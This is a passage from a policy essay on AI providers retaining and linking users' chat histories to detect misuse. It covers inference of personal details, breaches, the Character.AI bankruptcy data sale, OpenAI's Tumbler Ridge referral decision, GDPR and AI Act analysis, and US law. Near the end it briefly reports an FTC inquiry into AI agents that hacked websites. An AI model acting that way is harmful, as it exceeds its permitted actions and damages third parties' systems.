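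*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compares people's chats with the same people's search and video histories. People search with a few keywords, but in chats they describe problems at work, relationships and health worries at length. In October 2026, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* reported an extreme case in which a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single conversation, including demographic, economic and clinical details. Most conversations will reveal less, but this case required no special access or trick questions. So even a provider that never links sessions can hold a detailed profile of someone in one stored conversation.

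Linking histories lets a provider infer more about users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that the leakage of personal attributes can build up over repeated interactions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examines AI agents that remember their users. Every five sessions, a separate model uses the agent's accumulated summaries, without the original conversations, to choose a value for each of 24 items about the user. The same test would suit a monitor that deletes transcripts and keeps only notes, because deletion protects users only if the notes reveal much less than the transcripts.

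Inferences like these do not depend on the user's name, so hiding the account from reviewers, as Google does, offers limited protection. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* points out that guessing users' demographics becomes part of providers' business as they introduce targeted advertising. A history stored to detect misuse would also contain information that advertisers want.

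### Theft and misuse by staff

If a thief copies a provider's records once, the damage depends on how far back the records go. For a user who sends ten requests a day, the theft would expose about 300 requests under a 30-day retention limit, or 7,300 if the provider had kept two years of records. A short retention period helps less against an intruder who stays in the provider's systems for months and copies new text as it arrives.

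A careless mistake can expose as much data as a break-in. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

A monitor that stores less text can still keep the most damaging part. Brown and colleagues' per-user monitor keeps only the most suspicious prompts, and a blackmailer would probably choose many of the same ones. If the provider also stores safety scores, someone who steals the data can see which users the provider once considered dangerous, but not whether those judgments were correct.

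Employees may be able to read stored histories without breaking in. In 2022, a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had looked up private account information about critics of the kingdom. Linking makes this abuse easier because an insider curious about one person can open a single history instead of searching millions of separate sessions. The copying limits and tamper-proof logs that Anthropic promised in June 2026 address this risk.

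Governments can also demand stored text. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 620 for other user data in the first half of 2026, small numbers for a service of OpenAI's size. Still, a provider can't hand over text it has already deleted, though a court can order it to stop deleting, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times.

### When a company fails

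When a provider sells its business, users' stored conversations can pass to an owner they did not choose. Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported that the company planned to sell its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to people registered as minors. Users had discussed eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The records linked each chat to a profile and to data such as internet addresses.

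Besides what users had typed, the planned sale included risk scores that Character.AI's safety monitoring had given to users it flagged. A new owner would learn which customers had once seemed dangerous or vulnerable, perhaps without knowing how reliable the scores were.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to Character.AI's proposed data sale. They represented 41 states and the District of Columbia, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). They pointed to the company's privacy policy, which stated that it did not sell personal information for money. Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI* quotes their complaint that nothing in the agreement restricted what the buyer could do with the data after closing, "including selling it". They also objected that the buyer would not have to honour users' deletion requests. Under the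 November terms, the chats would move without users' further consent and the privacy promises would end at closing, Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

Character.AI replied that it was not selling to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, would keep the service running and needed the information so that people could still reach their characters and old chats. This is reasonable, since someone who has talked to a character for two years may not want a court to erase the conversations. But the company could have let each user choose between transfer and deletion, and the buyer does not need a right to resell the data to continue the service.

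The terms announced on 2 December meet part of the objection, because the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It could still receive those of minors who gave a false age. The winning bid was worth over $32 million, up from $10 million in cash in the original agreement. A judge must still approve the sale, with hearings due on 7 and 8 December.

A bankruptcy sale can include stricter conditions on the use of customer data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder and a non-profit institute agreed to pay $305 million for its customers' DNA data and accepted new limits on how they could use it, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

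Shorter retention for misuse monitoring would have removed only part of the data Character.AI could sell. Its users could return to old chats, so the company had a reason to keep them other than detecting misuse. But a provider can delete risk scores and monitoring logs on schedule, before any sale. A business that holds its own records is better protected if a provider fails, though its employees' privacy then depends on what happens to the business.

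### How a flag comes to serve new purposes

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed the case. OpenAI decided that her messages did not show the credible and imminent planning it required for a referral.

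The shooter also had a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found it only after the shooter's name became public, even though the company had a system for detecting banned users who return. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported the same sequence of events.

O'Leary did not describe what the second account contained, so outsiders can't tell whether finding it earlier would have changed anything. Its existence therefore doesn't prove that providers need to link accounts more thoroughly. OpenAI already had the text from the first account, had flagged it, and had brought it to the attention of its staff. The disputed decision, not to contact the police, came after that.

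What the police already knew about her is a strong argument that OpenAI should have reported her. She had a history of mental health contacts with them, AP reported, which OpenAI may not have known about. A message that falls short of a threat can mean more to somebody who knows that history. Some OpenAI investigators had wanted to refer far more cases than the 15 to 30 a year then typical, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that a safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has rejected the claim that those who made such decisions did not prioritise safety.

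OpenAI argued for restraint in reporting users because unannounced police visits can be distressing and raise privacy concerns, according to a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Mint describes a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him, and employees knew of no violence by him since. His case doesn't prove that OpenAI was right not to report him, because the danger may have been real. But most people who write about violence never commit it, so with a lower threshold for reporting, police will visit more homes where nobody was in danger.

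OpenAI had apparently begun to lower its threshold before the attack. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" earlier. The new criteria let the company refer a user who has not discussed a target, a method and a time. She wrote that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

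The minister then asked OpenAI to re-examine messages it had flagged over the previous year, The Logic reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that such reassessments were already under way. A user whom a reviewer had decided not to report in 2025 could therefore be reported to police in 2026, even if they had written nothing since. OpenAI could not have reassessed the messages if it had deleted them after deciding not to refer the user. People will disagree about whether this is a reason to keep such records or to delete them.

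The number of referrals seems to have risen steeply. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. At that pace, a year would bring over 800 referrals, roughly 27 times the upper end of the older figure of 15 to 30. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things. They also don't show how often a referral prevented violence or led the police to a harmless person. Figures on those outcomes would be the most useful ones OpenAI could include in its first Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

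OpenAI also uses linked histories to decide how to respond to people in distress. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can consult when a later one suggests a risk of suicide or violence. The notes last for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These gains could help the at-risk users themselves. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained errors. An error could affect how the model treats someone in later conversations.

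OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Notes it introduced to help suicidal users could then be used to detect misuse split into harmless-looking requests. Each extension may be sensible, and a tragedy makes the benefits easy to see, but the loss of privacy is spread over many people who may never hear of it. Governments also push for changes. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canada to bring chatbots under a planned law, while experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* called for caution. A provider's promise to use records for only one purpose offers limited protection if the provider can change that promise after the next emergency.

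### Questions people do not ask

People may stop asking sensitive questions if they believe somebody could read them, even if the provider links nothing and no employee looks. The best-known evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism then fell. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a drop in Google searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

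Both studies measured what people did, which is more reliable than asking them. But they relied on totals, so they can't show who stopped reading or why, and other events in the news may have contributed. They also concerned secret state surveillance. Someone who fears the police may not react the same way to a company that checks for malware.

Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from users' own reports. In *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024), a man who had discussed a pay rise with a chatbot worried that it might call his boss. The researchers concluded that feeling monitored can make users hold back. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that some women feared a chatbot might flag their conversations about abortion, or that the government might subpoena them. Yet participants in that study had shared sensitive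 details about their sexual and reproductive health.

Users who worry about privacy do not always change their behaviour. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants had done nothing to protect their privacy in conversations where the chatbot seemed empathetic, though some had restricted how they used it. For one participant, whose father had died, a linked history was part of what made the service helpful, because the chatbot remembered earlier conversations about grief and used them to offer reassurance.

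Interviews can reveal fears that don't appear in usage figures, but they can't show how common self-censorship is. They also tend to miss people who avoid chatbots altogether because of such fears. A provider could learn more by recruiting volunteers, randomly assigning them to different retention periods, telling them which one applied, and comparing the subjects they raised. The experiment would still miss people who declined because they didn't want anyone to study their chats.

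The banks and law firms that could not adopt Anthropic's Fable 5 under the 30-day rule changed their behaviour partly because of professional duties and contracts, so their response is little guide to what a private person would be willing to ask. Someone who decides not to describe a symptom leaves no record, so the provider can't count the people its monitoring deters.

### People in other users' chats

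Stored histories can also expose people who never accepted a provider's terms, such as the administrator's sister, whose pregnancy may be in its records. Users describe their patients, tenants, children and former partners, and share other people's emails and photographs. The Texas teenager in Mint's account sent ChatGPT photos of cheerleaders at his school along with his fantasies about killing them. The cheerleaders could not have known the photos were there, opted out or asked OpenAI to delete them.

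That case also shows that more privacy for the user does not always benefit third parties. The cheerleaders had a strong interest in somebody noticing the conversation, whereas a colleague whose divorce comes up in a user's request for advice has an interest in nobody reading it.

Linking can create profiles of people who have never used the service. Six employees might separately ask for help with the same difficult manager. A system that linked their accounts, or matched their requests by content, could assemble a file on her health, temper and marriage from one-sided claims she has had no chance to correct. A monitor doesn't need to do this to find intruders, but the stored text would make it possible.

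Account settings do little to protect people whom users discuss in their conversations. Character.AI's exclusion of under-18 users covers children's own accounts and the data associated with them. If a mother discussed her son's eating disorder from her own account, that conversation would presumably go to the buyer with the rest of her history.

Deleting chats sooner protects third parties without requiring them to do anything. Removing names before storage also helps, but a phrase such as "my sister, who teaches at the village school" can still identify one person. To ask everyone mentioned in its users' chats for consent, a provider would first have to identify them, which would create a new record about each person.

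## Checking the monitoring against European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. If the freight company is based in the EU, the GDPR protects its administrator and the sister and colleagues she mentions in her chats. It also applies to American providers that offer services in the EU. The regulation permits monitoring for misuse, but whoever does the monitoring has to justify it, so a provider must be able to show why it needs 30 days of records. A data protection officer, who checks an organisation's compliance, would first establish who has to supply the justification.

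### Who is responsible

The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the administrator asks a work question through her employer's account, the freight company is normally the controller and the AI provider is its processor. If she uses a personal subscription, the provider is the controller from the start.

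The provider's role changes when it stores and links her requests for its own safety purposes. The freight company did not ask the provider to search for intruders among all the provider's customers, and may be unable to switch the search off. Under Article 28, a processor that oversteps its instructions and decides for itself the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A contract can describe the monitoring as the customer's instruction, but courts look at who actually makes the decisions. Anthropic's 30-day rule overrode customers' zero-retention terms, so it would be hard to present the rule as their instruction.

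As a controller, the provider needs its own legal basis for the monitoring, must tell the administrator about it and must answer her requests for access or deletion. It may still have these duties if the customer stores the data. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while going door to door, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for data without having access to them. A provider that writes the monitor's rules and receives its safety signals could also be jointly responsible.

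The provider's role also affects whether a hashed user identifier counts as personal data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. As Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. A processor, however, is treated as being in the same position as the controller, so if an app developer can match each hash to a user, the hashes are also personal data for OpenAI when it works on the developer's behalf. If OpenAI monitors as an independent controller, it could argue that the hashes are anonymous in its hands, but that argument fails once a stored prompt reveals who the user is.

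### The legitimate-interest test

A controller must base its processing on one of the six grounds in Article 6. Consent does not work, because an intruder would refuse it and an employee can rarely refuse her employer freely. Contractual necessity is also a weak ground, because the Court interprets it strictly and the administrator has no contract with the provider. Unless the provider has a legal duty to monitor, the remaining ground is *legitimate interest*, which has a three-step test. The provider must have a legitimate purpose, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) stresses that the controller carries the burden of proof at every step.

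**Purpose.** The interest must be lawful, precisely articulated and present, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2024). "Preventing customers from using our models to break into computer networks" is specific enough to test, while "safety" is too vague. The GDPR's explanatory recitals, which guide its interpretation, recognise fraud prevention (recital 47) and network and information security (recital 49) as legitimate interests, but only for processing that is strictly necessary.

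Recital 49 most clearly covers a provider that protects its own systems, for example against stolen logins. The intruder in the running example is attacking the freight company's network, so the provider would have to rely partly on that company's interest. The GDPR allows this, but under the EDPB's guidance the interest must belong to one or more specific third parties, and a provider must not confuse it with a broader public interest, as EU Law Analysis (2024) points out. The freight company is a specific third party, but the people who might die in a future biological attack are much closer to the public at large.

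In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent and prosecute crime, because that aim was unrelated to its commercial activity. An AI provider therefore has a stronger case if it describes the monitoring as a way to protect its own service from abuse, and from the resulting liability and lost business, than if it says the monitoring protects public security.

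At the necessity step, the provider must consider whether it could achieve its purpose by means that restrict people's rights less, and must use only data that are relevant and limited to what it needs, according to a summary by the EDPB (2024). This is the hardest step for a uniform 30-day rule to pass. Checking a whole session and then deleting the text is less intrusive, and so is preserving an account's history only after a flag. A monitor can also work from a small selection of messages, as in Azarafrooz's benchmark. These alternatives don't prove that 30 days is unnecessary, but the provider has to show that it is necessary, and no provider has published the evidence.

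The provider must then balance its interest against the effect on the people it monitors. Under Recital 47, their reasonable expectations matter. A chatbot user may expect an automatic check for obvious crimes but not expect the company to compare her questions with a stranger's. The data are intimate, almost everyone affected is innocent, and a mistake can lead to someone losing their account. In the provider's favour, a single missed intrusion can expose the data of many people, and more of it than the provider stores about any one user.

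Safeguards can change the result, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The law firm William Fry notes that complying with the GDPR does not count as a mitigating measure. Deleting text on time and answering access requests would therefore not count, because they are already obligations. Notifying people after a reviewer has cleared them, or paying an outside auditor to examine the access logs, could count in the provider's favour.

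Checks within a session would probably pass this test, and linking one account's sessions could pass if the provider limits it to dangerous subjects and can justify the period. Comparing every customer's requests with everyone else's is the hardest to defend, particularly if investigators can trace a match to a person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024) support this case-by-case approach, but they concern legitimate interest in general and do not settle whether AI monitoring passes. They first appeared as a draft for public comment.

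### Limits on storage and reuse

Even with a legal basis, the provider must follow Article 5, which requires data minimisation (using no more data than necessary for the purpose), storage limitation (keeping data no longer than necessary for that purpose) and purpose limitation (no later use incompatible with the original purpose).

Two rulings show how strictly the Court applies the time limit. *Digi* (2022) concerned a Hungarian internet company that copied customer data into a test database to repair a fault, then left the copy in place. The Court held that the company could not keep the copy longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors. In a 2023 case, the German credit agency SCHUFA had kept information about people's release from their debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted it after six months. The Court ruled that SCHUFA could not keep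 the information longer than the register did.

By the same reasoning, the provider needs a separate retention period for each purpose. If it keeps text to connect requests made a week apart, that purpose cannot justify two years of storage after a reviewer has cleared the administrator. The provider might want to use the text to train its classifier not to repeat the mistake, but then it has to explain why a version without her account details would not be enough.

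Purpose limitation also matters when a provider passes a case to the police. Recital 50 treats reporting possible criminal acts to an authority, in individual cases, as a legitimate interest, so a provider can report a serious threat it finds while protecting its service. But the *Meta* ruling makes it difficult to collect and keep everyone's records in case the police need them.

Sensitive data create a more serious difficulty. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer may be buying them for somebody else. The administrator's question about a nausea tablet would probably qualify too, whether the patient was herself or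 her sister. Under the *Meta* ruling, one sensitive item can bring a whole set of data under the prohibition if the company collects the data together and cannot separate them, and a month of stored conversations will contain many such items.

A provider that is only a processor can rely on whatever exception applies to its customer, but a provider that is a controller needs its own. Explicit consent is impractical, and the exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. The provider's best argument may come from *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court applied the prohibition to a search engine only within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. But in *Russmedia* (2025), the Court required the operator of an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. A misuse monitor does not closely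 resemble either service, and the Court has not said which approach would apply to it.

Article 10 restricts data about criminal convictions and offences in a similar way. In *GC and Others*, the Court applied it to information about criminal proceedings that had not ended in a conviction. It is less clear whether a company's own suspicion falls under Article 10, and national laws differ. A provider can reduce the risk by recording that a request matched a category of dangerous content, without describing the administrator as a suspected hacker.

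### The assessment, access and erasure

A provider must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A monitor that combines people's records to score them systematically and on a large scale clearly needs one. Article 35 requires the assessment to describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them. The provider should use the assessment to compare how well the monitor detects misuse with longer and shorter histories, though it does not have to publish the result.

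The administrator can ask for a copy of her data. This includes her prompts and should also include any suspicion score linked to her account, because the Court held in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank employee who was also a customer asked who had looked at his records. The Court held that people can learn when and why an organisation consulted their data, but usually not which employees did so. The same rule would let the administrator find out that a reviewer at an AI provider had opened her sessions, even if the provider never notified her.

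The provider can withhold details that would harm other people's rights, such as the name on an account it has linked to hers. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit assessment, the Court required the company to explain intelligibly how it had used a person's data to reach the result. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or court, which decides what to disclose. A regulator could examine a disputed link between two accounts in the same way.

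Linking requests by content alone makes it harder for people to access their data. Article 11 does not require a controller to keep extra information just to identify people, so a provider that stores embeddings without linking them to accounts may be unable to find the administrator's entries. She could still help the provider find them by supplying the text of her question.

She can also object to the monitoring because of her particular situation. The provider must then stop using her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If it has no such grounds, she can have the data erased. An intruder can object too, and the provider may not yet know whether a request comes from him or from someone like her. This is a reason to keep the data briefly while the provider checks, but not to permanently store the data of everyone who objects.

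A pending case, *Bisdom Gent*, could clarify what a correction must achieve. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports the opinion that Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court, gave on 1 October 2026. She took the view that someone who objects may seek erasure, and that the national court must assess whether the Church has compelling grounds to refuse. Her opinion does not bind the Court. If the Court agrees, a provider that marks a false flag as "cleared" but leaves the accusation in the user's file would face a similar objection.

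### Decisions made by software

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law or has the person's explicit consent. Refusing to answer the administrator's Thursday question would probably not be significant enough, but closing an account she needs for her job might be. The contract exception would not easily cover her, because the provider's contract is with her employer.

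A provider can fall under Article 22 even if it only produces a score and somebody else makes the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a credit agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The Court held that the calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same could apply if a provider sends a safety signal to the freight company and the company dismisses the administrator largely because of it.

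Token human involvement is not enough either. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. A reviewer at an AI provider who approves hundreds of closures a day without reading the surrounding history would be open to the same criticism.

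Article 22 therefore protects the administrator from being banned without human review, but a proper review requires a stranger to read her conversations. A provider can limit this conflict by reserving human review for cases where it intends to take serious action and letting software close the rest without action.

### The rulings against general data retention

Since 2014, the Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. It struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), and in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it ruled against national laws that required general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. *SpaceNet* (2022) concerned a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. The Court held that keeping the data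 even this briefly could be a serious interference, because the records allowed very precise conclusions about people's private lives.

These rulings do not make Anthropic's 30-day rule unlawful. They concern retention that a state imposes, mostly under a directive on electronic communications, and a conversation with an AI model is probably not a communication between people in the sense of that directive. A company that retains records by its own choice has to satisfy the GDPR instead. Customers can also choose another provider, at least in theory, whereas nobody can opt out of a national law. (An employee has less choice, since her employer picks the service.)

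The reasoning is still relevant because courts interpret the GDPR in light of the same fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. A court would have difficulty treating prompts, which contain what a person was thinking about, as less revealing than telephone records, which show whom somebody called and from where. A provider that stores everyone's text because a few users are dangerous should expect a judge to ask why it did not choose a narrower group.

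The Court also accepts some forms of retention. A state may target people or places connected with serious crime, or order a company to preserve existing records once there is a suspicion. The second closely resembles preserving an account's history after a flag. In a 2024 ruling on France's online piracy agency, the Court accepted general retention of internet addresses, provided that companies kept them strictly separate from other data so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about private lives. The nearest equivalent for an AI provider is to store account identities apart from conversations and join the two only for a documented investigation.

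### Whether the AI Act can justify retention

The strongest legal argument for monitoring comes from the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, including risk from the models' use, and to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. If misuse split across sessions creates a systemic risk, a provider could argue that the Act obliges it to look for such misuse, and that Article 6 of the GDPR therefore permits the monitoring as compliance with a legal obligation.

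The argument gives some support to the aim of monitoring but much less to a particular retention period. A legal obligation under Article 6 needs a clear and foreseeable basis in law, but Article 55 lets the provider choose the mitigation and does not mention keeping prompts, linking accounts or a 30-day retention period. Elsewhere, the same Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The absence of a similar rule for general-purpose models suggests that the legislators did not intend to require providers to store everybody's conversations.

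The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so a provider cannot use the Act to avoid its GDPR obligations. If a court did interpret Article 55 as an order to retain all users' text, the retention would no longer be the company's own choice, and the rulings against general retention would become much more directly relevant. A provider that argues for this interpretation could therefore defeat its own case for retention.

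Article 55 can still strengthen a case based on legitimate interest, because it shows that the EU considers reducing systemic risk important. That helps with the first step of the test and with the balancing. The duty to document serious incidents also supports keeping records of a confirmed attack for longer than ordinary records. The provider must still show that it needs to keep a month of text from the administrator and everyone else. No court or authority has ruled on how far Article 55 can justify such retention.

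### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The law may change in the providers' favour. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Its Article 88c would let companies treat developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest. The Council, which represents the member states, moved this from an article to a recital in May 2026, but the Irish presidency restored it in September as Article 88 bis. The Council agreed on its position in October, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The institutions can start negotiating only then, so the current GDPR still applies.

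| Subject | Law in December 2026 | Council's position | Likely effect on a misuse monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest | Three-step test, case by case | Names AI development and operation as possible legitimate interests | Easier first step |
| Sensitive data | No exception for legitimate interest | New AI exception, excluding data that users give a system in deployment | Little help with stored prompts |
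| Coded or hashed data | Status can depend on who holds them | New article explaining when a person is identifiable | Clearer status for hashed identifiers |
| Access requests | Provider can refuse excessive ones | "Abusive intention" can make a request excessive | Easier to refuse floods of near-identical requests |
| Data breaches | Report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely | Report within 96 hours if a high risk is likely | Later notice to the authority if somebody steals histories |

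Critics and supporters disagree most about Article 88 bis. The privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, with no real additional safeguards. The September draft quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) is narrower. It allows processing for a legitimate interest "in accordance with Article 6(1)(f)", which contains the three-step test. European Law Blog makes a more persuasive criticism. It argues that necessity and balancing would formally remain, but courts and companies may examine them less critically if the legislators declare the purpose legitimate in advance.

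The word "operation" covers users' prompts and any third parties' data in them, as well as training. The change would help a misuse monitor most with broad aims, such as preventing biological attacks, that do not fit neatly under recitals 47 and 49.

The proposed exception for sensitive data would help even less, because a recital excludes data that the AI system receives directly during deployment, such as the administrator's question about the nausea tablet. A provider could therefore gain a clearer legitimate interest in monitoring and still lack an exception for much of what it stores.

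Hashed identifiers will probably still be covered by the law in most cases. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council kept the existing one. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council's new Article 25a would follow a 2025 judgment under which the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient. The Council also wants a single EU-wide list of high-risk processing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. If the list included large-scale analysis of chatbot conversations, providers could no longer dispute that they need an impact assessment.

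The Commission had also proposed to weaken Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted that the Council's compromise text in early 2026 omitted that change. In June, a draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). A provider that closes accounts automatically should therefore not count on a looser rule.

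### What no authority has decided

No European data protection authority appears to have published a decision on whether an AI provider may link users' histories to detect misuse. Earlier action concerned other matters, such as the training data and lack of age checks that led Italy's authority to temporarily stop ChatGPT in 2023. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and deploying AI models, subject to case-by-case assessment. It also told authorities to distinguish risks to people whose data helped train a model from risks to people who use it. It did not approve a retention period for misuse monitoring.

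The administrator could get a decision by complaining to her national authority. Ireland's authority would often take the lead, because most of the large American AI companies have their EU headquarters there. Article 36 also requires a provider to consult the authority before it starts monitoring if its impact assessment finds a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take another six in complex cases.

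## Checking the monitoring against United States law

No general federal privacy statute in the United States requires a provider to justify its monitoring before starting it. If the freight company is American, its administrator's lawyer has to find a specific rule that the provider has broken, and few rules cover what a provider does with records on its own service. The Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on the subject, bans unauthorised access but exempts conduct that the service's provider authorises, according to the text reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*. The federal wiretapping law largely exempts parties to a conversation, which may include the provider because users address their prompts to its own model.

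A provider has less freedom when it has made a promise about privacy, when it wants to share a conversation with someone else, or when a court or the police demand one.

### Promises about privacy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Deception is usually easier to prove against a provider that monitors its users, because the FTC can compare what the provider promised with what it did, without deciding whether 30 days is too long.

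The agency has brought such cases over retention. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the government accused it of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and undermining parents' deletion requests. The accusations rested partly on a children's privacy law. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading products, the FTC treated it as unfair to apply a looser privacy policy to data collected under a stricter one. A provider that widens its exceptions for flagged text, as Anthropic did between June and July 2026, is therefore safest if it applies the new wording only to later conversations.

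Enforcement of this kind also gives providers a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The inquiry centres on AI agents that hacked websites, so it may never address data retention. It could push the companies to keep fewer records, but it could also push them to keep more, since a regulator that asks whether they took reasonable precautions gives them a reason to do so.

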